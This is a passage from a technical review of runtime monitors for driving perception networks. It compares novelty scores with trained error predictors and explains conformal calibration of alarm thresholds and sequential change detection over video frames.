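| Maps without weak activations | 0.810 | 11% | 0.841 | 49% |
| Rahman's pooled activations | 0.795 | 48% | 0.846 | 34% |

The miss rates are weak evidence of which input is best, because each predictor has its own threshold and the paper gives no false alarm rates. On BDD100K, the AUROC only varied between 0.797 and 0.810 as the share of activations set to zero changed, while the miss rate ranged from 11% to 35%. Rahman's results also come from a different detector. Full maps have no clear advantage in AUROC over three numbers per map. Yatbaz and colleagues left testing under distribution shift to future work.

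Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did test under distribution shift, but on everyday photographs rather than driving frames. They label an image unsafe if the detector, YOLOv8, misses at least one person. Their predictor combines the detector's feature maps with an image vector from DINO, the vision model described earlier. Two small encoders turn the combined features and the DINO vector into two vectors of 64 numbers each. Training makes these two vectors point in similar directions for safe images and different directions for unsafe ones. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them.

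They compared it with novelty scores fitted to the detector's features on safe images. The shifted images came from six groups, such as sketches, cartoons and bad weather:

| Score | AUROC for missed people, ordinary images | AUROC, shifted images (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 0.525 | 0.524 |
| ViM | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 | 0.689 |
| Trained predictor with DINO | 0.929 | 0.803 |

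On ordinary images, the novelty scores were barely better than chance at predicting perception errors, as expected from Guérin and colleagues' argument. Two of the scores became useful under distribution shift, when unfamiliar images and perception errors coincide more often. The trained predictor got worse under shift but still outperformed the novelty scores on average.

Its practical value fell much more than its AUROC. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. In bad weather, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, and over all six groups from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and new kinds of image, but its results contradict this. On sketches, ViM and nearest neighbours did better than the trained predictor.

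Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only their method learned from labelled failures. A predictor that used the same labels but only DINO features reached 69.1% on ordinary images, so the detector's features helped. They did not try a predictor that used the detector's output. Crowding may explain part of the result, as in the lidar tests, so even the number of detected people might be a strong baseline.

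### A faulty network in familiar weather

The simulator study by Grewal and colleagues includes a test of the top right cell of the table. Besides drives in bad weather, it uses drives in ordinary sunshine by steering networks with deliberately introduced faults. The table compares SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor described earlier, with an ensemble, whose score is the variance of the steering angles from ten separately trained networks. It shows the share of failures each method predicted, averaged over warning times of one to three seconds:

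| Cause of the failure | SelfOracle | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 95% | 100% |
| Moderate bad weather | 84% | 92% |
| Faulty network, sunshine | 57% | 95% |

SelfOracle did much worse when the weather was familiar. It still predicted more than half of the failures in familiar weather, probably because the camera's angle to the road becomes unusual as the car leaves its lane. Consistent with this explanation, it caught 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead.

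The ensemble's result is harder to interpret. The ensemble seems to have consisted of newly trained, fault-free networks that scored recorded frames from the faulty drives. If so, it also responded to unusual views and had no access to the fault itself. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for the autoencoder, but the steering network is small, and running five copies of a modern detector would take much more computation.

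### One scheme for three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues propose to end the dispute by dividing the work among three monitors. The first would check whether the vehicle is within its operational design domain, using data such as its position. The second would compare the input with the training distribution before the network runs. The third would look for signs of failure in the network's activations or outputs, and engineers should judge it only by whether the outputs were wrong.

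They tested one of each on the runway detector for landing aircraft. The input monitor checked four image statistics: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The failure monitor applied boxes to the last-layer values of each detected runway. All figures are shares of all images:

| Images | Wrong outputs | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct outputs rejected | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: correct outputs rejected |
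|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

About 21% of the ordinary images that the input monitor rejected had wrong outputs. This is almost the same as the error rate in all images, so rejecting images at random would have worked about as well. The figure for the box monitor was 38%. Under strong noise, the input monitor rejected every image, while the box monitor caught fewer than 6% of the errors, probably because it can check only runways the detector has found.

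On ordinary images, the three monitors together caught 48% of the errors but also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images. They rejected 41% of the images in total, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains from combining monitors as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but independent random rejections would add up in a similar way. The contrast between ordinary and noisy images is better evidence for using more than one monitor.

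Knowing the driving conditions may not be enough to predict errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained classifiers to predict missed objects on BDD100K from the weather, type of road, time of day and image measurements such as contrast. A decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier did no better than random alarms. Their own rule-based monitor raised false alarms on only 1.4% of frames but caught about 4% of the errors. It caught none when only missed cars in a region ahead counted as errors. The published figures are not fully consistent. Errors caught and errors missed should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47% of frames.

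### Do activations add anything to the outputs?

Even if activations predict errors, the network's outputs might contain the same information. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on two networks. One of them, LaneSegNet, uses seven cameras to map the lanes around the car. They counted a frame as a failure if the average Chamfer distance between its predicted lanes and the matching true lanes was more than 0.5 m. Chamfer distance averages the distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other.

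The novelty score was the negative log-density under a Gaussian mixture, after principal component analysis. The trained probes were small neural networks. For the outputs, a probe read 167 numbers describing the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature and overlap. The table gives AUROCs on 4,439 validation frames:

| What the monitor reads | Novelty score | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
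| Camera features, averaged over each image | 0.636 | – |
| Camera features, lower half of each image | 0.679 | 0.753 |
| Bird's-eye features in a 2 × 2 grid | 0.729 | 0.773 |
| Camera and bird's-eye features | – | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes only | – | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and both kinds of features | – | 0.811 |

Novelty predicted errors here, and keeping some spatial detail helped. But a monitor that used only the outputs beat every monitor that used only activations. Adding activations to the outputs changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.008. Across five training runs, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Combining the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs gave a change of +0.007, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.015. These intervals are consistent with a small gain but not a large one.

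The other network, VAD, plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A planned path counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. VAD failed on 31.4% of the 5,119 validation frames. Novelty predicted these failures at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.500 for camera features and 0.526 for bird's-eye features. A probe on the planning features reached 0.844. A probe on the car's own state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.900, and adding the planning features lowered this to 0.890.

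The comparison is partly circular, because the planned path helps define the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore also tested failures that depend on things the output monitor could not see:

| Failure | Planning features | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touching the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Again, the activations brought no clear gain.

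A weaker baseline would have reversed the main result for VAD. The planning features reached an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's state and command alone and 0.815 for the path and command alone. Overall AUROCs can also mislead, because large heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. For paths that ended more than 10° off the human's heading, the planning features scored 0.910, but the driving command alone scored 0.795. On sharply curved paths, every monitor scored close to chance.

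The audit covers only two networks, neither an ordinary object detector, and more powerful probes might extract more from the activations. The lane measure ignores missed and invented lanes. The VAD errors are open-loop, meaning that the researchers compared the planned path with a recording and the car never drove it. Most importantly for shift monitors, the audit tested no deliberate shift. Novelty did not predict planning errors within one collection (AUROC 0.500), but this result does not show whether it would in fog or with a new camera. The output monitors might also fail under those conditions.

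These results count against Dario and colleagues' claim that every monitor that reads activations is an error detector. On ordinary data, activation novelty ranged from useless to moderately good at predicting errors. Filtering Indian street images by novelty brought modest gains, and rejecting distant pixels had mixed results on four driving datasets.

### A test worth copying

The audit's method is more widely useful than its numbers. A team with a novelty score could adapt it as follows:

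1. Define an error before fitting anything, and add a second definition that depends on facts hidden from the monitor, such as a missed pedestrian near the car.
2. Split the data by drive, so that neighbouring frames stay together, and choose every setting and threshold without using the test drives.
3. Train a small classifier to predict errors from the outputs and the car's state, including the number of objects, their confidence, size and distance, and the car's speed.
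4. Train the same classifier again with the novelty score as an extra input, and compare the two on identical frames.
5. Resample whole drives, with replacement, a few thousand times to get an interval for the difference in AUROC.
6. Repeat the comparison separately for conditions such as turns and night driving, and on drives with a real shift that was absent from the training data.

The last step goes beyond the audit and matters most for a shift monitor, because a score that doesn't improve error predictions on ordinary drives may still improve them a lot in snow. If it doesn't improve them in snow either, the team can justify the monitor's alarms only as warnings that the detector's accuracy is unknown.

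### When to run both

Running both kinds of monitor makes sense when a car may meet conditions outside its labelled data and the team has enough labelled errors from within those data. The absence of a warning from the error predictor is reassuring only on familiar input, and the shift monitor helps detect when the input is unfamiliar. Dario and colleagues check the input first and then the network's behaviour.

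Using both monitors causes more false alarms. In the runway test, the input monitor rejected correct outputs on 15% of ordinary images, the box monitor on 7%, and the two together on 20%. Responding differently to each kind of alarm would reduce the harm. The car might briefly slow down and rely more on another sensor after an error alarm, but restrict where it drives and save the frames for labelling after a lasting shift alarm.

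A shuttle on a fixed route with plenty of labelled data might need only an error predictor, as long as its route and sensors stay the same. A team without labelled errors can build only the shift monitor, and should not claim that the monitor detects failures.

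## Setting the alarm threshold with held-out driving data

Setting the threshold at the novelty score that 95% of the training frames stay below makes it too low, because fitting adapts the score to chance features of those frames, so new frames score higher.

Suppose a layer has 512 normally distributed features and the engineer fits a Mahalanobis distance to 2,975 independent frames, the number in the Cityscapes training set. The squared distances of those frames average exactly 512. For new frames from the same distribution, the average is

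*D*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − *D* − 2) = 512 × 2,976/2,461 ≈ 619

A threshold that flags 5% of the training frames would then flag about 92% of new ordinary frames. With 100,000 independent training frames, it would flag about 6% of new ones, and shrinkage would also narrow the gap between the two rates. Nearest-neighbour scores are affected more severely, because every stored frame is at distance zero from itself. The exact-matching monitor for stop signs raised alarms on a third of new images for the same reason.

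### Conformal p-values

The remedy is to set the threshold on ordinary frames that played no part in training the network or fitting the score. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard way to do this, which uses only the ranking of the scores:

1. Hold out *n* ordinary frames as a calibration set.
2. Compute and store their novelty scores.
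3. For a new frame with score *s*, compute *p* = (1 + number of calibration frames scoring at least *s*)/(*n* + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if *p* is at or below a chosen level *α*.

With 99 calibration frames and a level of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when at most four of them score at least as high as the new frame. An ordinary new frame is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This method works for any score, whatever its distribution, unlike fitting a gamma curve, which gave one of SelfOracle's variants a useless threshold.

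The threshold guarantees that an ordinary frame raises an alarm with probability at most *α*, provided that the calibration frames and the new frame are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally probable, so nothing systematic distinguishes the new frame from the held-out ones. Independent frames from the same distribution meet this condition, but a frame from another camera does not. The engineer must also fix the layer, pooling and shrinkage before looking at the calibration scores.

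The "plus one" counts the new frame itself. Hashemi and colleagues leave it out, which raises the expected false alarm rate only from 5% to 5.9% with their 100 calibration frames. The omission matters more at very low levels, because without the "plus one" the p-value can be zero, which raises an alarm at any level.

### How many frames a rare alarm needs

With *n* calibration frames, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so the size of the calibration set limits how rare false alarms can be. At 20 frames a second, a camera records 72,000 frames an hour. Limiting false alarms to an expected one an hour therefore requires a significance level of 1/72,000 per frame and at least 71,999 calibration frames.

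| Calibration frames | Smallest p-value | Expected false alarms an hour at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 713 |
| 2,040 | 0.00049 | 35 |
| 71,999 | 0.000014 | 1 |

The middle row matches the braking experiment in Cai and Koutsoukos's *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). They trained their monitor on 8,160 images from the CARLA simulator and calibrated it on 2,040 more. At 20 frames a second, raising an alarm whenever a frame scored higher than every calibration image would have caused a false alarm about every 100 seconds. They avoided this by using a martingale, a running measure of evidence, to combine p-values over several samples or frames.

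### Why an hour of video is not 72,000 observations

A camera could record 71,999 frames in only an hour, but they would all come from one drive, probably on one day and in one kind of weather. At 50 km/h, the car moves about 70 cm between frames, so each frame adds very little new information.

The variety of drives, routes and days in the held-out data matters more than the number of frames. Suppose one ordinary drive in 50 passes through a long tunnel, where every frame scores far higher than on open roads. An engineer who records 20 three-minute drives collects 72,000 frames, but there is a 67% chance that none of the drives includes a tunnel. In that case, the monitor would raise an alarm throughout every tunnel. If the engineer instead records 200 such drives and keeps one frame in ten, the total is still 72,000 frames, but the chance of having no tunnel falls to about 2%.

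In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's ordinary simulated drives, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed limit sign badly, which lowered the p-values until the car had passed the sign. They acknowledge that successive frames are correlated, and treat them as exchangeable only within a short window. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes more generally that the order of such data carries information, which violates the symmetry the standard method needs.

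An alarm threshold can fall well short of its target detection rate on new driving scenarios. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) calibrated a monitor that predicts whether a planned path will end in a collision. Their 40,455 simulated frames came from only 90 episodes of 30 scenarios, and they split the data so that no scenario appeared on both sides. On the unseen scenarios, a conformal threshold meant to flag 90% of dangerous paths flagged 77.5% with one model and 80.5% with another.

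Correlation matters less when the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. In simulations of such series, Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, found that the loss of coverage was roughly proportional to the length of the dependence divided by the length of the calibration series. If frames depend on each other for ten seconds, or 200 frames, the loss with 72,000 calibration frames would be on the order of 0.3 percentage points. That is tolerable at a level of 5%, but it is 200 times a level of 1/72,000. If weather and road type count as part of the series, the dependence can last for hours or days.

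### Calibrating by drive, thinning and separate thresholds

The easiest precaution is to assign whole drives to either fitting or calibration. A random split of frames puts near-duplicates in both sets, which makes the threshold too tight again, as if it had been set on the training data. The main drawback of splitting by drive is slightly less control over the sizes of the two sets.

Calibrating by drive goes further and treats each drive as a single observation. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, prove a guarantee of this kind for the predicted gap between a car and other road users. They score each drive by its worst moment, so the guarantee holds however the moments within a drive depend on each other. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*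 (2026) also uses one score per trajectory to calibrate a threshold for distances between perception features.

For a shift monitor, each drive's score would be its highest frame score. With 150 calibration drives and a level of 10%, the threshold is the 15th highest of these maxima, which guarantees that at most 10% of ordinary drives contain any false alarm. This guarantee is easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate per frame. However, 150 drives cannot support a level below 0.7%. A threshold based on maxima is also high, so the monitor will miss mild shifts more often. The calibration drives must be similar in length to those on the road, because longer drives have higher maxima.

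Chang and Ahmed tested their method on 300 real drives, using half for calibration. Coverage was between 93.3% and 96.7% for a target of 90%. They evaluated only one moment per drive, so the results are little evidence of how the method performs when taking the maximum over a long recording.

Thinning the data, for example to one frame every ten seconds, stops two minutes at a red light from contributing 2,400 nearly identical frames, so the frame count better reflects the amount of evidence. But an hour of driving then yields only 360 frames, and collecting 71,999 would take 200 hours. The remaining frames also still share conditions such as the day's weather. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) states that using several observations per group requires the groups to be exchangeable, as well as the observations within each group. Shuffled frames from each drive can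 meet this condition, but the guarantee then covers a randomly chosen frame of a new drive, not a run of consecutive frames.

A single threshold can meet its target false alarm rate overall and still have a much higher rate in one driving condition. Suppose 10% of ordinary driving happens at night and night frames score highest. A pooled threshold with a 5% false alarm rate could flag half of all night frames and no day frames. If the monitor is meant to accept night driving, the engineer can calibrate a separate night threshold to bring the night rate down to 5%. The car needs a reliable signal, such as a light sensor, to select the threshold, and each condition needs its own calibration drives.

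Chang and Ahmed's results for single cities show how dividing the data can make calibration erratic. Their calibration produces a safety correction, which they subtract from the predicted gap. With all three cities together, the correction was 1.43 m. With 50 calibration drives per city, it was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh, 0.66 m in Boston and 2.70 m in Singapore, where a few large errors in the calibration drives determined the result. They sensibly decline to rank the cities on this basis. A prediction that took unfavourable outcomes into account needed corrections of only 0.02 to 0.24 m, so a better score can make calibration on small sets less erratic.

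### The rate for the calibration set in hand

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. A carmaker has one set, and its monitor may have a higher rate for as long as it uses that set. If the scores are continuous and the frames independent, the true rate for a given set follows a known distribution:

rate ~ Beta(*ℓ*, *n* + 1 − *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is (*n* + 1)*α* rounded down

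The relative spread of the true false-alarm rate is about 1/√*ℓ*. With 100 frames and a level of 5%, *ℓ* is 5, and the true rate lies between about 2% and 9% for nine calibration sets in ten. With 71,999 frames and a level of 1/72,000, *ℓ* is 1, and about one calibration set in 20 gives a threshold that produces more than three false alarms an hour instead of the intended one. Reducing the relative spread to 10% at this level would take 100 times as many frames.

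Bates and colleagues also show how to adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds at every level for, say, 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points, one of their adjustments raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would then take about 332,000 independent calibration frames, or half as many if the engineer fixes a single level in advance. The larger p-values also make the monitor less sensitive. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), which tests a related method on a simulated car and aircraft, notes that the average guarantee strictly requires a new calibration set for every test run. It treats this as impractical, and as unnecessary when the set is large.

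### A limit on false alarms is not a limit on misses

Conformal calibration uses only ordinary frames, so it can't guarantee that the monitor will detect shifted ones. Random scores would still give valid p-values, and at a 5% level they would flag only 5% of foggy frames. Hashemi and colleagues kept false alarms near 5%, but their monitor mostly missed mild noise that already harmed the detector.

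A limit on misses requires labelled examples of what the monitor should catch. The calibration data of Marques and colleagues included 3,471 frames with paths that led to a collision. Giving more weight to calibration frames from similar scenes raised the share of dangerous paths flagged to 89.6% and 88.4%, close to the 90% target, but the monitor then also flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths. A shift monitor calibrated this way on foggy frames would have a limit on misses only for similar fog.

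### Tuning with examples of expected threats

Examples of shift could still help in choosing the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* with 24 monitors for small-image classifiers, including ones based on Mahalanobis distances and boxes. They used nine threats, such as unknown classes, blur and adversarial changes. For each monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on each of four sets of images: ordinary images alone, and ordinary images combined with the threat in question, with the other eight threats, or with all nine.

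Tuning worked best when the threat was known. Adding images of that threat to images of the other eight brought no significant gain over using those eight alone, because the added images were too small a share of the set. When the threat was unknown, ordinary images alone were the better choice. With the best tuning rule for each set, they beat ordinary images plus generic threats on one summary measure and matched them on another. Assorted corruptions are therefore a poor substitute for knowing the specific threat, such as fog.

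The study doesn't show that tuning should replace conformal calibration in a car. It tested the detection of misclassifications, so even the ordinary images needed labels showing which outputs were wrong. On measures that balance misses against false alarms, the tuned thresholds did better than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs, but they raised more false alarms. At 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate that is acceptable on a set of test photographs could make the monitor unusable. It seems safer to set the threshold from ordinary drives and use examples of expected shifts to check what the monitor misses.

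### When ordinary driving changes

Seasons, roadworks and ageing cameras gradually make old calibration frames less representative. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) lists several families of conformal methods for dependent or drifting data, including ones that update their predictions online. Many of these methods were designed for forecasting, where the true value is known soon after the prediction, but a driving system rarely gets feedback on whether an alarm was false.

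Weighted methods need no such feedback. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, give each past score a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1:

*p* = (1 + sum of *w*ᵢ over past scores at least as high as *s*)/(1 + sum of all *w*ᵢ)

Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary formula. Their method keeps adjusting the weights so that recent p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The false alarm probability is at most *α* plus a term that measures how much the distribution of the score sequence changes when the new score is swapped with an earlier one. This term is zero for exchangeable data but could be large for video, because such a swap can greatly disturb a series with strong short-term dependence, as Barber and Pananjady point out.

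Weighting also limits how small the p-values can get. If each frame counts 0.1% less than the one after it, the weights add up to at most about 1,000, so no p-value can fall below about 0.001, however long the recording is. On seven collections of time series, none of them from driving, the method's average calibration error was 0.025 to 0.029, compared with 0.038 to 0.044 for fixed conformal calibration.

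A more serious drawback for a shift monitor is that the method also adapts to anomalies. Martinez Gil and colleagues found that it flags the start of an anomalous stretch and then quickly treats the new scores as normal. They consider this an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms, but in a car that drives into fog, the alarm could stop while the fog is as thick as before. Updating the calibration set only between drives, with recordings that someone has checked, would avoid this but make adaptation slower.

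## Combining scores across a video stream

On a camera that records 20 frames a second, a monitor that tests each frame separately at a 5% significance level raises about one false alarm a second. A much stricter level would fix that but would miss mild shifts. Fog usually lasts for thousands of frames, so a monitor can combine evidence from several of them before it raises an alarm. Doing so increases the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a shift and the alarm.

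### Delay against false alarms

The shortest possible delay depends on how much the shift changes the scores. Let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores after the shift and the scores before it. Khalili, Bardey and Smyth, in *STREAM-OOD*, a 2026 workshop paper on traffic cameras, give a lower limit for any rule whose false alarm probability is a small number *α*:

average delay ≥ log(1/*α*)/*D*

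If the scores are normally distributed and the shift raises them by *δ* standard deviations, *D* is *δ*²/2. With *α* at 1%, a shift of one standard deviation takes at least about 9 frames to detect. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 147 frames, or 7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 100 m. These figures assume independent frames, so delays on real video are longer.

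A team can limit the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, or it can require a long average time before the first one. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that these two approaches are incompatible. A rule with a finite average time is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so it cannot also keep the probability of ever raising one at 1%. For a car that stays in service for years, the average time is the more realistic target. But a few very long runs can keep the average high even when many false alarms come early, so a requirement should also limit the probability of a false alarm within, say, the first hour.

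### Averages and counts over a window

A moving average replaces each score *s*ₜ with the mean of the last *n* scores:

*A*ₜ = (*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + … + *s*ₜ₋ₙ₊₁)/*n*

Sämann and Gross's averages over 50 frames separated dawn from other conditions. If frames were independent, averaging 50 of them would cut the score's standard deviation by 86%. If neighbouring frames instead have a correlation of 0.95, which falls geometrically as frames get further apart, averaging cuts it by only 29%, as much as averaging two independent frames would. Averaging also delays the alarm, by about 25 frames if the score jumps to a new level and the threshold lies halfway between the old and new levels.

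Another simple rule raises an alarm when at least *k* of the last *n* frames have a p-value of *α* or less. With *α* = 5%, *k* = 5 and *n* = 10, a window of independent ordinary frames meets the condition with a probability of 0.0064%, which is about five windows an hour. If the frames depend on each other, the probability can be as high as *nα*/*k*, or 10%. The probability for real video lies between these figures, so an engineer has to measure it on ordinary drives.

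Counting frames prevents one flash of sunlight from triggering the rule, but it ignores how extreme each score is, so even a completely black image takes five frames to trigger it. The rule is also weak at detecting mild shifts. If 30% of frames in light fog have p-values of 5% or less, a given window of ten independent frames has only a 15% chance of triggering it.

### Cumulative sums

A window has a fixed length, although a strong shift needs only a few frames and a weak one needs many. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this choice by adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold *b*:

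*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log[*g*(*s*ₜ)/*f*(*s*ₜ)])

Here *f* is the density of scores in ordinary driving and *g* is the density after the shift. Without the zero, the sum would tend to keep falling in ordinary driving, and a later shift would take longer to detect. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) notes that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay for a given false alarm rate if *f* and *g* are known and *f* does not change over time.

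In practice, *g* is rarely known. One of Guo and Su's solutions is to use *f* moved upwards by the smallest shift worth detecting. For scores *z*ₜ standardised on ordinary driving and normally distributed, the rule then amounts to

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *a*)

where *a* is half that smallest shift. With *a* = 0.5, a standard approximation for independent frames gives the following figures at 20 frames a second:

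| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 seconds | 10 frames |
| 9.3 | 1 hour | 19 frames |

Making false alarms 77 times rarer less than doubles the detection delay. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, derive the same pattern for scores that depend on each other. As the threshold rises, their upper bound on the delay grows linearly and their lower bound on the time to a false alarm grows exponentially. They assume that a predictor of other road users' paths switches between a low-error and a high-error state. Their monitor compares pairs of successive errors, in blocks of 50, with pairs from ordinary driving and adds up the differences using a CUSUM.

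The guarantee is an advance on assuming independence, but the test is less convincing. Guo and Su created the shifts by moving recorded paths by up to 1 m. They report an average delay of 17.5 steps, although the published algorithm can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block.

Their 2025 paper describes a trip from a busy city centre to an airport, where prediction errors are high in town and low on the motorway, so one threshold can't suit both. They estimate the current state from the errors and change the threshold to match. This could be dangerous for a shift monitor, because fog that raises the novelty score might also switch the monitor to its more tolerant threshold. Setting the threshold from a separate signal for the road type would avoid that.

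### A running bet against the p-values

CUSUM needs a model of the scores, whereas conformal p-values need only their ranking. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk (2019) describes a way to combine p-values as a gamble. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the p-values are independent and uniform, meaning evenly spread between 0 and 1. A betting function *f* gives the return for each possible p-value. It can't be negative, and its average over the interval from 0 to 1 has to be 1, which makes the game fair. After *n* frames, the capital is

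*M*ₙ = *f*(*p*₁) · *f*(*p*₂) · … · *f*(*p*ₙ)

If the hypothesis is true, the expected capital after the next frame equals the current capital, which makes the capital a martingale. The probability that it ever reaches *C* is then at most 1/*C*, so an alarm threshold of 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

The power martingale uses *f*(*p*) = *εp*^(*ε*−1), with *ε* between 0 and 1. At *ε* = 0.5, this is 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Three frames in a row with p-values of 0.01 raise the capital from 1 to 125, enough for an alarm. The best *ε* depends on the shift, so some monitors average the capital over all values of *ε*.

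Betting without a model of the scores doesn't seem to delay detection much. In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), delays at equal false alarm levels were not significantly worse than those of the best statistics computed with full knowledge of the distributions before and after the change. However, those tests used independent observations, unlike video frames.

### One road sign, ten bets

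Suppose an odd road sign stays in view for ten frames, each with a p-value of 0.05. Each frame multiplies the capital by 2.24, and together they multiply it by 3,125. Starting from 1, the capital passes 100 at the sixth frame, after 0.3 seconds. If the p-values were independent, the probability of ever reaching 3,125 would be at most 0.032%. But all ten p-values come from the same sign, so they are not independent and this bound does not apply. A car may pass several such signs in an afternoon.

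Each p-value can still be uniform on its own. The game is unfair because the first frame with the sign makes it possible to predict what the next nine will probably be, so a player who bets on low p-values keeps winning. A higher threshold only postpones the problem, since a sign that stays in view for 14 frames would be enough to cross a threshold of 72,000.

Betting once every few seconds removes most of the repetition but delays the alarm. Alternatively, the monitor can average the returns within each block of frames and multiply only the averages. The sign then multiplies the capital by 2.24 instead of 3,125. An average of fair bets is fair even if the frames within a block depend on each other, but the guarantee still requires the blocks to be independent. The most practical remedy is probably to run the complete rule on held-out ordinary drives and set its threshold from the highest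 value in each drive, as in calibration by drive. This works for averages, CUSUMs and martingales.

Conformal methods for time series often score a whole window instead of single frames. *CODiT* (2022) trains a model on ordinary windows to respond in a predictable way to changes in their timing, and uses departures from the expected response as the novelty score. It computes *n* p-values for the window and combines them by Fisher's method:

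*F* = −2(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)

For independent, uniform p-values, *F* follows a chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, so ten values of 0.05 have a combined p-value of about 0.000007. This method limits false alarms per window and uses the order of the frames, which a product of single-frame bets does not. Applying the formula to successive frames would bring back the sign problem.

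### A late shift and a fresh start

A martingale that starts once and runs for the whole drive can also be slow to detect a change that comes late. The expected capital stays at 1 in ordinary driving, but only because a few rare runs reach very high values. In a typical run at *ε* = 0.5, the capital shrinks by about 18% a frame. After an hour, it is so small that fog that produced a p-value of 0.01 in every frame would take about seven minutes to raise it to 100. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay of such a martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

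The solution is to let a new bet start at every frame. The conformal version of CUSUM follows the most successful of these bets, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure follows their sum:

*C*ₜ = max(1, *C*ₜ₋₁) · *f*(*p*ₜ),  *R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁) · *f*(*p*ₜ)

If the p-values are independent and uniform, either procedure with a threshold of 72,000 runs for at least 72,000 frames on average before a false alarm, which is an hour at 20 frames a second. The same fog would now trigger an alarm within seven frames, however long the car had been driving. In a simulation of independent scores, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas found that a restarted method was up to about 350 times faster than a martingale started once. Their version gives later starts less weight so that it still limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

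The guaranteed average is only a minimum. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) points out that engineers can find the threshold for a chosen false alarm frequency by simulation, using uniform random numbers as the p-values. The simulated threshold has the same weakness as the formula if the real p-values come from neighbouring frames.

### Emergency braking in simulated rain

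Cai and Koutsoukos tested martingales on an emergency-braking task in CARLA. A car approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network estimates the distance from camera images. In training, the simulator's rain setting ranged from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100. The rain grew heavier during each test episode, staying within the training range in 108 episodes and exceeding it in 92. In one of those 92, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

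One monitor decodes *N* random copies of each frame with a variational autoencoder, computes a p-value from each copy's reconstruction error and combines them in a martingale. A CUSUM then adds up the logarithms of the martingale over successive frames. The other monitor measures the distance of a frame's features from the centre of the training features, and computes a martingale over the last *N* frames. The table gives the range over several settings, with *N* at 5, 10 or 20:

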